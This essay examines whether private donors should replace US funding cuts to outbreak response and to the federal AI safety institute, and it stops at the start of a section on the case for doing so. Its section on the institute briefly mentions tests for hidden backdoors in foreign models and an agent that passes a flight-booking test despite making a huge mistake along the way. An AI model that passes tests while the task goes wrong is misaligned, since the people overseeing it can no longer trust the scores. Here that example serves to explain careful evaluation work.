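# Whether philanthropy should replace government funding cut from biosecurity and AI safety programs

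## What was cut from US health security, and what backfilling means

In 2025 the United States government cancelled most of its foreign aid awards, dissolved the agency that ran them, dropped a block of vaccine research and began shrinking its main public health agency, which has since lost more than a quarter of its staff. Some of the money had paid for global health security, which means preventing, detecting and responding to outbreaks that could cross borders. The government also changed the role of its small AI testing institute but kept its budget. Private foundations that work on pandemics and AI risks then had to decide whether to pay for what the government had dropped. That decision depends a good deal on exactly what was lost. This is hard to tell from headlines, because an American program can lose its money, its staff or its permission to operate while keeping the other two.

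Backfilling means that private donors pay for work that a government has stopped funding. In early 2025, for example, the US agreed to pay for health screening at Entebbe, Uganda's international airport, during an Ebola outbreak, and then withdrew. A foundation that paid the same organization to keep screening the same passengers would be backfilling. If its grant ran for six months, to keep the screeners in place until Uganda or another donor took over, it would be a bridge grant, which is backfilling with a fixed end. People confuse bridge grants with open-ended commitments because the two look identical at first, but a bridge funder has to stop paying when the grant ends, even if no one else has taken over.

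Two other kinds of giving are often called backfilling. If the foundation set up wastewater testing at Entebbe that no government had ever paid for, that would be a new program. It might be a very good one, but the passengers would still go unscreened. If the foundation instead gave the money to a US agency so that federal employees could do the screening, that would be a gift to an agency. The government would keep its authority, data and staff, and it could turn the gift down or leave it unspent.

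A backfilling donor hopes to preserve capacity, meaning the trained people, laboratories, data, contacts and legal authority that let an institution do its job. A lapse is the loss of capacity that occurs when funding stops and nobody replaces it. Donors also worry about the offset rate, the amount by which government spending falls for each private dollar given to the same purpose. If a foundation gives $10 million to a disease surveillance network and the government cuts its own contribution by $4 million in response, the offset rate is 40 cents on the dollar and the network gains only $6 million.

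### How a program loses money that Congress has granted

Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, which has no legal force. Congress then passes an appropriation, which provides money by law, usually with an expiry date. The agency obligates the money by signing a grant or contract (an "award") that commits it to a recipient. Finally, the agency pays out cash as the work proceeds, in payments that budget analysts call outlays. A setback at any of these steps can hurt a program, and news reports tend to call all such setbacks "cuts".

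The US response to Uganda's Ebola outbreak ran into most of these problems in about a month. The fullest account is *Statement of Nicholas Z. Enrich* (Enrich, 2025), a day-by-day chronology given to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. During the response, Enrich was the civil servant running the global health bureau of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which then managed most American aid abroad.

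Congress was providing about $10 billion a year for global health, and the bureau had the main responsibility for spending it. But on January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a pause and review of foreign aid, and organizations with USAID awards received stop-work orders. The Ebola outbreak came to light in late January. Secretary of State Marco Rubio issued a waiver for life-saving work on January 28. On paper, the response resumed on February 1, when Enrich approved Ebola activities by the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN children's agency UNICEF and the Red Cross federation.

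Almost no money moved. According to Enrich, staff of Elon Musk's associated cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), had shut off access to USAID's financial systems. On February 12 he told his superiors that IOM was ready to screen passengers at Entebbe but had not begun because it could not draw its advance. One political appointee replied that he was appalled that IOM was holding out over "a short-term cash flow problem". HealthDay's *U.S. Cancels Ebola Aid in Uganda Despite Elon Musk’s Claims* (2025), a summary of reporting by the New York Times, says that the screening organization resumed work with its own funds after a gap of more than two weeks. The government terminated the contract anyway, on the night of February 26.

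Protective equipment was held up by a lack of permission, which more money would not have fixed. The US had already bought about 27,000 sets, which were in a warehouse that the World Health Organization (WHO) managed in neighboring Kenya. A separate executive order forbade dealings with WHO. Enrich repeatedly asked for permission to use the existing WHO agreement, but officials ordered him to move the equipment without WHO or be fired. His team found a slower route through UNICEF. The administration terminated the UNICEF agreement too, on February 26, before any of the equipment had moved.

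The bureau also lost 374 workers in late January because of stop-work orders on support contracts. They were close to half its workforce and included most of its technical experts. Dismissals and forced leave removed most of the rest. By March 2, the bureau had gone from 783 positions to about 67 people, and its budget and operations team had gone from 51 to 4. A bureau with so few people can't spend an appropriation properly, even if everyone above it wants it to, because it needs staff to write the awards and check the invoices.

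Administration officials contradicted Enrich's account. Peter Marocco, who ran foreign assistance at the State Department, wrote on February 24 that he had approved every Ebola program he knew of, and he later blamed career staff for "malicious over-compliance". Musk told the cabinet that Ebola prevention had been restored immediately. Enrich is a whistleblower whom the agency had put on leave, so he is a party to the dispute. Still, his dates and emails are specific, and according to HealthDay's summary, the government ended at least four of five Ebola contracts in Uganda. The newspaper's sources were former USAID officials, so its account may not be fully independent of his.

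Terminating an award does not by itself return the money to the Treasury. The executive branch can commit it to something else or leave it uncommitted. Withholding or delaying appropriated money is called impoundment, and it can cut funding even without a formal decision, because money still uncommitted when it expires is lost. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, counted about $27 billion in uncommitted bilateral economic aid at the end of March 2025 and saw little sign of significant new commitments in the following months.

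A rescission openly cancels money that Congress has already appropriated. The administration requested one on May 28, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service records, and the resulting Rescissions Act cut $500 million from the main global health account, according to KFF (2026), a health policy research organization. The administration also fought in court over global health funds that were about to expire. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025) reports that, after several rulings, the Supreme Court let the government cancel a portion of those funds before the fiscal year ended, and that further proceedings are on hold until a separate case is decided.

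The president's budget request gets the most press of any stage but does the least immediate harm. For fiscal year 2027, which begins in October 2026, the president requested $5.1 billion for the main global health account, compared with $9.4 billion appropriated for 2026, according to KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2027 President's Budget Request*. A donor who rushed to cover the $4.3 billion difference in April 2026 would have been replacing money that Congress had not yet cut.

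### USAID and outbreak work abroad

Nearly the whole agency was affected in the same way as the Uganda response. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), another sheet in the same series, last updated in August 2026, reports that US bilateral funding for health security, which goes to individual countries, was $1.25 billion in fiscal year 2024. The money paid for laboratories, disease surveillance, training for epidemiologists and safer handling of pathogens. The number of formal partner countries grew from 17 in 2014 to more than 50 in 2024, and partner countries improved in 9 of 15 technical areas between 2018 and 2023.

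The administration notified Congress on March 28, 2025 that it intended to dissolve USAID, and completed the dissolution that July, when the surviving programs moved to the State Department. Litigation has changed little. A federal judge ordered the government to pay for work completed by February 13, 2025, but did not stop the cancellations, and KFF reports that some of those payments are still outstanding.

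The two figures given for the scale of the terminations, 83% and 86%, are almost certainly the same count at two dates. In late February 2025 the State Department gave a figure of 5,800 cancelled contracts, or 92%. On March 10 Rubio announced that 83% of programs were being cancelled, which he put at 5,200 contracts, with about 1,000 to be kept. CBS News' *Secretary of state says 83% of USAID programs are being canceled* notes that he did not explain the drop from 92%. Reversals account for at least part of it, since the Center for Global Development compared two leaked lists and found 373 awards on the "retained" list that had earlier been on the "cancelled" one. Later in March Congress received what appeared to be a complete list, with 898 active awards and 5,341 terminated ones, 141 more than Rubio's round number. Miolene, Jerving and Saldinger (2025), in *The USAID awards the Trump administration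 killed — and kept*, calculated from that list that 86% of awards had been terminated.

Neither percentage is a share of money, a point much commentary gets wrong. The terminated awards had a total face value of $75.9 billion, but the government had already committed $48.2 billion of that and paid out much of what it committed. KFF's *Analysis of USAID's Active and Terminated Awards List* (2025) identified 770 health awards, of which 615 had been terminated. Those made up 80% of the health awards but 67% of the uncommitted money ($12.7 billion of $19.1 billion). KFF warns that even the dollar figure may be too high, because some award values seem to have included appropriations that Congress had not yet made.

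To approximate actual activity more closely, the Center for Global Development weighted each award by the money committed to it in fiscal years 2024 and 2025. On that measure, the cancellations came to about 34% of USAID's work, with a range of 24% to 53% depending on how one treats awards missing from both lists. The estimate was 87% for the category USAID labelled "pandemic influenza and other emerging threats", compared with about 21% for HIV programs and about 10% for humanitarian relief.

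The actual spending data did not match the forecast. A later Center for Global Development analysis found that USAID's outlays on pandemic and emerging threats rose in fiscal year 2025, from $491 million to $606 million. New commitments fell from $747 million to $590 million, a drop of 21%, far less than the 84% that an updated version of the forecast had implied.

Spending in fiscal year 2025 partly reflects timing, because the year includes about three months before the cancellations began. The Center for Global Development also points out that officials reversed some cancellations and never carried out others, and that ending a contract can trigger large payments. It cites press reports of internal estimates that closing the agency might cost as much as $6 billion. A dollar spent in 2025 could therefore have paid for surveillance in a district hospital, a contractor's severance bill, or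 something done in 2024. The spending data show that "87% of pandemic funding vanished" is false as a statement about cash in 2025, but they don't measure how much outbreak detection survived.

Staff numbers are less ambiguous. USAID had about 50 people supporting outbreak response abroad, and KFF reports that six remained in the early weeks of the administration. HealthDay also reports a drop from more than 50 to six, and says those six had to handle Ebola, Marburg virus, mpox and preparedness for bird flu. Both may rely on the same New York Times reporting, so they may not be independent evidence. The figures also date from February 2025. The State Department's reorganization plan that May included an Office of Outbreak Detection and Response, which takes over this work at least in name.

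The arrangement replacing USAID is smaller by design. In mid-2025 the plan was for 718 State Department staff to take over everything USAID had run, which is about 6% of USAID's staffing by the Center for Global Development's count. The administration's America First Global Health Strategy of September 2025 replaces many separate projects with multi-year agreements between the US and each recipient country, and expects most countries to be self-reliant by the end of their agreements. Every agreement signed so far includes outbreak work, with a target of detecting dangerous outbreaks within seven days. KFF's analysis of the agreements also finds that the administration plans to give these countries billions of dollars less over five years than they got in the previous five.

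Congress has continued to appropriate money for health security, including $1.1 billion for bilateral programs in fiscal year 2026. Funding is less certain for two international bodies. In fiscal year 2024, the US gave $100 million to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against diseases with epidemic potential, and $250 million to the Pandemic Fund, which gives preparedness grants to poorer countries. The administration cancelled or suspended money for both. Congress has since called for contributions at the 2024 level, but in August 2026 KFF still listed the status of that money as something to watch. The CEPI money is also available for only one year instead of the usual two, which leaves less time to release it before it expires.

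### The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) kept nearly all of its funding but lost a large part of its workforce. For fiscal year 2026, the president proposed cutting its budget from $9.17 billion to $4.32 billion. Congress enacted $9.15 billion, according to a chart by ASPPH, the association of public health schools. The president's request would also have abolished CDC's Global Health Center and most of its programs in other countries. Congress kept funding for CDC's global health work at the previous year's level of $693 million, according to KFF's *FY 2026 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies* (2026). For 2027, the president requested roughly level funding for that work.

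The staff cuts went ahead regardless. On April 1, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. ordered a 25% cut in staff and a 35% cut in contracts, according to NPR (2025). The Global Health Center, which had about 550 employees, lost a branch of 22 people, and its director was transferred to the Indian Health Service. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the administration fired more than 1,300 CDC employees, then reversed about 700 of the dismissals the next day, attributing them to a coding error, Devex reported. Within the week, a judge temporarily halted dismissals during the shutdown.

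The October cuts reached staff who respond directly to outbreaks. Debra Houry, formerly CDC's chief medical officer, told reporters that notices had gone to two entire classes of the Epidemic Intelligence Service, the "disease detectives" whom CDC sends to outbreaks, and that two of the recipients were on their way to an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Newsday reported that the cuts also included the leadership office of the Global Health Center and all six of CDC's regional offices abroad. Later reversals limited the damage on paper, but some of the people who got a dismissal letter on Friday and an apology on Saturday probably started looking for other jobs.

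How many people has CDC lost overall? Two counts exist, and they agree better than they first appear to:

- Johnson, Harduar Morano and colleagues (2026), in *Changes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, use federal personnel data, which show 12,934 employees in January 2025 and 9,453 in March 2026. That is a fall of 27%, and the figures include a small sister agency.
- A union-backed analysis, which CBS News' *CDC staffing drops 30% as layoffs, retirements and resignations reshape agency* reported in October 2026, starts from 12,705 in March 2025. By May 2026, 3,539 had left and another 271 were on paid leave and barred from working. That leaves about 8,895 people at work, a fall of 30%.

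The union's figure is larger mainly because it extends two months later and includes people who are still paid but aren't allowed to work. Including them seems right for judging capacity.

CDC has replaced few of the staff it lost. ABC News reported in *CDC lags in hiring behind other health agencies after DOGE cuts* (2026) that the union found 95 new hires between January and July 2026, which the union described as about one for every six people laid off or put on leave. That comparison leaves out everyone who resigned or retired. The ratio is about one in forty for the full loss of 3,810. The union also counts roughly 50 "zombie" programs, which Congress has funded but which have few or no staff. ABC News's examples are mostly about chronic disease (smoking, epilepsy, sickle cell), so they are weak evidence about pandemic work. They do show that a program can be funded and still have no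 staff for over a year. The health department replied that CDC continues to deliver on its critical responsibilities and is hiring "strategically".

Johnson and colleagues also surveyed 624 current and former CDC workers in early 2026. They found that 99% thought the changes had reduced the agency's ability to respond to a pandemic, and 94% said their own unit could no longer fully achieve its mission. These numbers deserve some caution because the researchers reached about 5% of the workforce and recruited by word of mouth, on LinkedIn and through employee and alumni groups, so angry people were probably overrepresented. The specific complaints are more informative than the percentages. For example, one laboratory worker described struggling to buy basic reagents and having equipment break with no replacement.

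CDC, however, claims in its annual report on global work that it has staff in more than 60 countries and supported over 210 outbreak investigations in 2025. The agency's report on itself is no more neutral than a union's, but it does suggest that CDC still has a working, if depleted, international operation, whereas USAID's outbreak team no longer exists.

The next threat to that operation concerns who controls it. On May 6, 2026, the State Department presented a plan, still only a proposal, to scale back CDC's work abroad. CDC staff nicknamed the plan "rent-an-epidemiologist". *New Plan Scales Back C.D.C.s Work on Diseases Abroad* (Mandavilli, 2026) reported that neither the scientists posted overseas nor their leaders in Atlanta had any say in it beforehand. In November 2026, CDC's director, Erica Schwartz, acknowledged that employee trust was at an "all-time low" (Heckman, 2026, *CDC director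 acknowledges employee trust is at an ‘all-time low’*).

### Vaccine contracts

On August 5, 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development under its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and drugs against pandemics and deliberate attacks (HHS, 2025). An mRNA vaccine instructs the body to make a fragment of a virus, which sets off an immune response. The department's stated reason was that these vaccines do not work against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and influenza.

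The 22 affected mRNA vaccine projects were worth nearly $500 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025). People often describe this as the cancellation of more than $500 million in contracts, which slightly overstates the total. Several of the projects were also not contracts. HHS cancelled or terminated some projects outright, including work on a vaccine against H5N1 bird flu by Moderna and the University of Texas Medical Branch. It removed the mRNA portion from others, restructured some collaborations with the Defense Department, and rejected pre-award proposals from companies such as Pfizer and Sanofi Pasteur. These differences matter to a private funder because a half-finished trial has staff and samples to save, while a rejected proposal does not.

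An earlier cut may have been larger. In May 2025 the department revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, as The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reported. Moderna's bird flu work is also among the 22 projects, and it is unclear whether the August total includes any of the same money. If there is no overlap, the two decisions, which both went ahead, cut almost $1.1 billion.

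### State health departments and the coordination of policy

About 80% of CDC's domestic budget funds programs run by state, territorial, tribal and local bodies, according to an article in POZ, a health magazine, which also describes health departments around the country grappling with sudden cuts in federal money. States would therefore have absorbed a large part of the proposed halving of CDC's budget. Congress's 2026 appropriation averted that, but it did not guarantee that the money would arrive on time or that CDC would have the staff to manage the grants. It also does little for a county that has already let its epidemiologist go.

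Coordination is the cheapest function on the list and the hardest to price. Before 2025 the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, coordinated the health security work of USAID, CDC, the Defense Department, the State Department and others. The first Trump administration published a strategy in 2019, and the Biden administration updated it in 2024. The second Trump administration withdrew the 2024 version and had not issued a new one by August 2026, though the America First strategy covers some of the same ground. The United States also completed its withdrawal from WHO in January 2026, and the administration has declared that it won't be bound by the revised International Health Regulations, which set out who must report outbreaks to whom. The council was still trying to coordinate during the Uganda outbreak. Its deputy director wrote in February 2025 that he kept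 hearing of "personnel and funding obstacles" to a response he had been told was under way.

### The position in late 2026

Adding up the rows below would double-count some funding, because the bilateral health security total includes USAID's pandemic work and the CDC total includes CDC's global work.

| Function | Former annual budget | Present state | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral global health security, all agencies | $1.25 billion (FY2024) | Congress appropriated $1.1 billion for FY2026; the State Department now leads, through country agreements | KFF |
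| USAID work on pandemics and emerging threats | $747 million in new commitments (FY2024) | Carried out: agency dissolved, remaining programs moved to State in July 2025; some payment claims and expiring funds in litigation | Center for Global Development; KFF |
| USAID outbreak response team | About 50 staff; no separate budget figure | Carried out: six staff by February 2025, then dissolved with the agency | KFF |
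| Contribution to CEPI | $100 million (FY2024) | Cancelled or suspended; Congress has called for the 2024 level again; payment uncertain | KFF |
| Contribution to the Pandemic Fund | $250 million (FY2024) | Cancelled or suspended; Congress has called for the 2024 level again; payment uncertain | KFF |
| CDC as a whole | $9.17 billion (FY2025) | Budget cut proposed and rejected; staff cuts carried out and partly reversed, leaving 27–30% fewer people | ASPPH; Johnson and colleagues; CBS News |
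| CDC global health | $693 million (FY2025) | Abolition of the Global Health Center proposed and rejected; money level; a plan to scale back work abroad proposed in May 2026 | KFF; Mandavilli |
| mRNA vaccine development under BARDA | No annual figure; nearly $500 million across 22 projects | Carried out: cancelled, reduced or rejected from August 2025 | Bloomberg Law |
| State and local public health programs | About 80% of CDC's domestic budget | Deep cut to CDC's total proposed and rejected; health departments report sudden losses | POZ; ASPPH |
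| Coordination of health security policy | No separate budget figure | 2024 strategy withdrawn and not updated; withdrawal from WHO completed in January 2026 | KFF |

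## The federal AI safety institute: a flat budget and a changed remit

Congress gave the federal government's AI safety office $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a report on a July 2026 House hearing. Meanwhile, the administration rewrote the office's mission, removed a director after four days and stopped the office from publishing its test results. A donor who reads that the office is "gutted" might assume its budget was cut, which is mostly not the case.

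The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, where it has remained. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

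### What the institute does

The institute's main job is to test new AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their public release, under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that no law requires companies to hand over their models or anyone in government to act on the results. The same article describes the institute's staff as some of the strongest technical people in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on models at OpenAI.

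According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, testers first build an evaluation, a set of tasks that stands in for a real danger, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They then run the model on those tasks, usually with extra software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The score depends heavily on that software, so testers have to try several setups to find out the most the model can do. Finally, they read hundreds of pages of the model's output to check whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was broken.

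Reading the output matters even more for AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, gave the example of an agent that books a flight and passes the test because the tester only checks that the booking exists, even if the agent made a huge mistake along the way. His comments appear in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), the most detailed recent account of the institute's condition.

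Some of this work is hard to do outside government. Evaluations of chemical, biological and nuclear risks need expertise from the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and judging foreign AI programs properly requires classified intelligence. The institute also drafts technical standards and has agreed to share research and testing with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

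### The mass dismissals of February 2025

The story that the institute had been "gutted" began with Axios's *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff*, from February 2025. According to Axios's sources, NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of its semiconductor program. The targets were probationary employees, recent hires with weaker job protection. The institute probably looked so exposed because it was little more than a year old. It had also lost its leader that month, and its staff were left out of an international AI summit in Paris.

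That article described what NIST was preparing to do. Three months later, another Axios article, *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, reported that the institute had narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE.

Budget papers support the milder version and show nothing like the collapse of USAID's outbreak team. In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, positions in the account that pays for the agency's laboratories fall from 2,675 in 2025 to 2,450 in 2026, or 8%. Positions in the group of programs covering AI, quantum science and biotechnology fall from 385 to 373, or 3%. Some of these budgeted positions may be vacant, and the figures don't separate the institute from the other programs. The Associated Press mentions departures from the institute but gives no number.

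### A new mission and a longer list of tasks

The name that Axios reported in May 2025 still included "safety", and a draft press release kept the institute's responsibilities largely the same. The name that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June dropped the word. Craig Burkhardt, then NIST's acting director, told the agency's advisory committee that the institute would now be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems (*NIST Announcements*, 2025). IFP describes the change as a shift towards national security risks and foreign developments.

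The testing of dangerous capabilities survived, and may even have moved closer to the center of the mission, since cyberattacks and bioweapons are clearly national security risks. Other subjects fared worse. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter pushes privacy, consumer protection and civil rights into the background and makes secrecy easier to justify. Whether a donor sees the new remit as a loss will depend on which of these risks the donor cares about, and the mission statement of June 2025 was not obviously bad news for a donor worried mainly about AI-assisted pandemics.

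The next month the administration published its AI Action Plan, which gave the institute a lot more to do. IFP sorts the tasks under four headings:

- bringing AI experts into government, through direct hiring and events such as hackathons
- building evaluations and standards, including tests for hidden backdoors in foreign models
- monitoring AI progress at home and abroad, and running the evaluations continuously
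- sharing the findings with industry and representing the United States in international standards bodies

The plan also calls for the institute to help establish a center where banks, utilities and other critical businesses would report AI-enabled attacks. None of this is binding, because the plan only says what agencies "should" do, and it came with no money of its own. The institute is short of money because it has much more work to do on the same $10 million a year, not because its budget was cut.

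### Leadership, publication and control in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, became the institute's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later, a decision that Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. The appointment may well have been temporary, but in November the institute still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who runs all of NIST, was also doing that job.

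The public also began to see less of the institute's work. In May 2026 the Commerce Department took down a section of its website describing testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation. Two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that testing was continuing as before. In June, according to Transformer, the administration took the more serious step of stopping the institute from publishing its assessments of models. The Associated Press confirms that publication stopped and says that in August members of Congress began asking why. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute, so the reason is still unknown.

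The timing is odd. An executive order from the same month, June, was meant to give the government a better view of new models before release, according to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Officials may therefore know more about the dangers of new models than they did in 2025, while outside researchers and the public know less.

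Even inside government, the institute's findings seem to have had little effect on a major decision in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two powerful Anthropic models. The institute appears to have tested the model at issue a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer's account of the decision mostly describes a struggle for influence among the Treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff, a former AI adviser and several business leaders. This interpretation relies on press accounts of private arguments, which tend to favor whoever talked to the reporter, but it fits with the institute's lack of legal power to make anyone heed its findings.

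The latest change is in who supervises the staff. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the institute to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the institute. On November 8 the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported that officials at the institute had been told to report informally to a White House office.

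Both reports describe the same direction but differ on how formal the arrangement is and on the motive. A White House official told The Information that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor and that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. The official's argument has some merit, given how little the institute mattered in the Mythos decision, and some observers think that proximity could also bring it more money. But if the institute can't publish, it has no way to show that nobody has altered its conclusions.

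The new arrangement may not last. Cairncross lost his job later in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is replacing him. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and a bipartisan group of House members has started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### How much money the institute has

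The institute's budget is small enough that accounting details matter, and it has been misreported as $55 million. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a blog post by a company that sells grant-writing software, describes that sum as the institute's operating budget and the largest allocation in its history. The text that accompanied the 2026 appropriation, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, provides "no less than" $55 million for all of NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million for expanding that work through the institute. The blog post also contradicts itself by later listing $10 million for the institute's operations.

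The figure of about $15 million, which IFP and Transformer both use, is sound but temporary because it includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund (TMF), a federal fund for upgrading government technology. IFP spreads the loan over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan dates from July 2024, before the institute was renamed, and its original purpose was narrower than the Action Plan's. NIST has committed about $6.2 million of the loan, according to TMF's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*.

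This is the closest the institute has come to a budget cut. Fiscal year 2026 ended in September, and if Congress repeats the $10 million, the institute will have about a third less to spend than it did the year before. Any unspent part of the loan would soften the drop. The $5 million difference is small by federal standards, but it would pay for about 14 technical staff at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each.

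The president's fiscal year 2027 request for NIST would add $16 million and 34 positions for AI, the only program increase in the agency's budget submission. The request would cut NIST's total budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by dropping one-off projects that Congress had added. Quantum science would lose $29.5 million and biotechnology $20.4 million.

Sources disagree slightly about how large this would make the institute's budget. IFP gives the request as $27 million, an $11 million base plus the $16 million increase. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, shows the budget growing from $11 million to $28 million. The $1 million difference is probably an inflation adjustment. NIST's submission adds $947,000 for inflation to its AI programs, which brings the program increase of $16.053 million to exactly $17 million. It's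 unclear why the base is $11 million when the appropriation was $10 million, though rounding or internal transfers could explain it.

A House bill to give the institute a permanent basis in law (H.R. 9363) would authorize $20 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored it, thinks the institute needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment to that effect but withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right number. Transformer's sources say a House rule capped the figure at $20 million anyway. The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

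### What a properly funded institute would cost

IFP has made the most detailed estimate of how much funding the institute needs, costing two versions of it. The limited version, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and do a little research on foreign AI. The equipped version, at $84 million, would carry out every task in the Action Plan that relates to preparing for advanced AI. The president's request would therefore pay for roughly the limited version.

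IFP built the estimates from the staff upwards. It listed the tasks, judged how many people each would need, and checked its numbers against staffing at UK AISI and conversations with people at evaluation organizations. Each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, which is a top-of-scale federal salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs. For the equipped version, the four groups of tasks come to the following:

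| Work | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and industry coordination | $10.2 million |
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |

That makes $52 million, which would pay for about 150 people if it all went to staff costs. The other $32 million covers leadership and support staff, a 10% allowance for overhead, and then contracts at 10% of the resulting total and computing at 8%.

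The estimate is weakest on computing. Applying those percentages as described, the equipped institute would spend somewhat under $6 million a year on it. That figure is based on a ratio to salaries, but the real cost depends on how many models the institute tests, how often, and how long each agent runs. Salaries are also approximate, since IFP acknowledges that using one rate for everybody overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. On the other hand, the institute could move people from building evaluations to running them once the first batch is finished, so it may not need to keep hiring. The $84 million is a reasonable but rough guess at the scale of the job.

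### The comparison with the United Kingdom

Transformer reports that UK AISI has "almost six times" the funding of its American counterpart, while the Associated Press puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The ratios differ because Transformer starts from $15 million, which includes the loan, and the Associated Press starts from the $10 million appropriation. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

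IFP's $84 million falls in the middle of that range, but this is weak confirmation because IFP used UK AISI's staffing as a benchmark. IFP also claims that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British effort as a share of total government spending. That looks too high, because US federal spending is roughly four times total UK government spending, which would put the equivalent nearer $350 million.

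UK AISI also has more than three times the staff and nearly twice as much money per person. The results show up in the documents that AI companies publish with new models. OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none from the American institute. The American institute may have reported its findings privately, but this is a poor showing for the country where the companies are based.

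Money explains only part of this. Like its American counterpart, UK AISI has no regulatory powers, but it works closely with the country's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The British institute got its influence by being close to the head of government, which the White House says it wants for the American one. Unlike the American institute, it still publishes its findings.

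### What a donor could do about it

Money is the easiest of the institute's problems for a donor to address, at least on paper. Going from $15 million to IFP's limited version would take another $11 million a year, which a large foundation could afford. Giving the money would be awkward for now, because Congress has not passed a bill that would create a nonprofit foundation to channel private support to NIST. It would also be odd to call the gift backfilling, since the institute's appropriation never fell and the president has already asked Congress to increase it by more than $11 million.

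The institute's staffing problem is only partly about money. Kratsios told the House hearing that the institute struggles to hire because testing experts can earn far more at private companies, and that he wants to bring people in for limited "tours of duty". A donor could help by, for example, supporting university researchers who join the institute on temporary assignment. But a fellowship program could not have protected Burns, who took the director's job at a government salary and was gone within the week because the White House did not want him.

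Donors can't buy the institute permission to publish. They could pay private evaluators to test the same models and publish their own reports, but AI companies decide how much access those evaluators get and can stop working with them. NIST's 2027 budget submission adopts a rule against spending federal money on publishing research unless a law requires it or an agency approves it in advance, so donors might usefully pay some journal fees. But this wouldn't help with the institute's assessments, which it used to release itself, because putting a finished report on a government website costs almost nothing.

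## The case for replacing the lost money

The strongest supporters of replacing the lost money argue that donors should pay for as much of the best work as they can, right away, regardless of how politicians might react. These supporters are former aid officials, a few funders who raised emergency money within weeks, and writers who point to the wealth of American foundations. Hardly anyone argues that private donors should replace everything the government cut. Even the first emergency fundraisers knew they could never match the lost money, as the Los Angeles Times' *Emergency fundraisers offer a lifeline to groups that lost foreign aid* (2025) reported.

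The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Outbreaks and misuse of AI won't wait for an election that might bring the money back.
2. Teams that took years to build break up within months of losing their funding.
3. The cuts have left good programs without a payer, and those programs come with trained staff and a known record.
4. American foundations and donors have enough money to rescue many of them.
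5. A donor who lets people come to avoidable harm in order to teach the government a lesson is using those people as a means.

So donors should pay now and argue about whose job it was later.

### Danger during the gap

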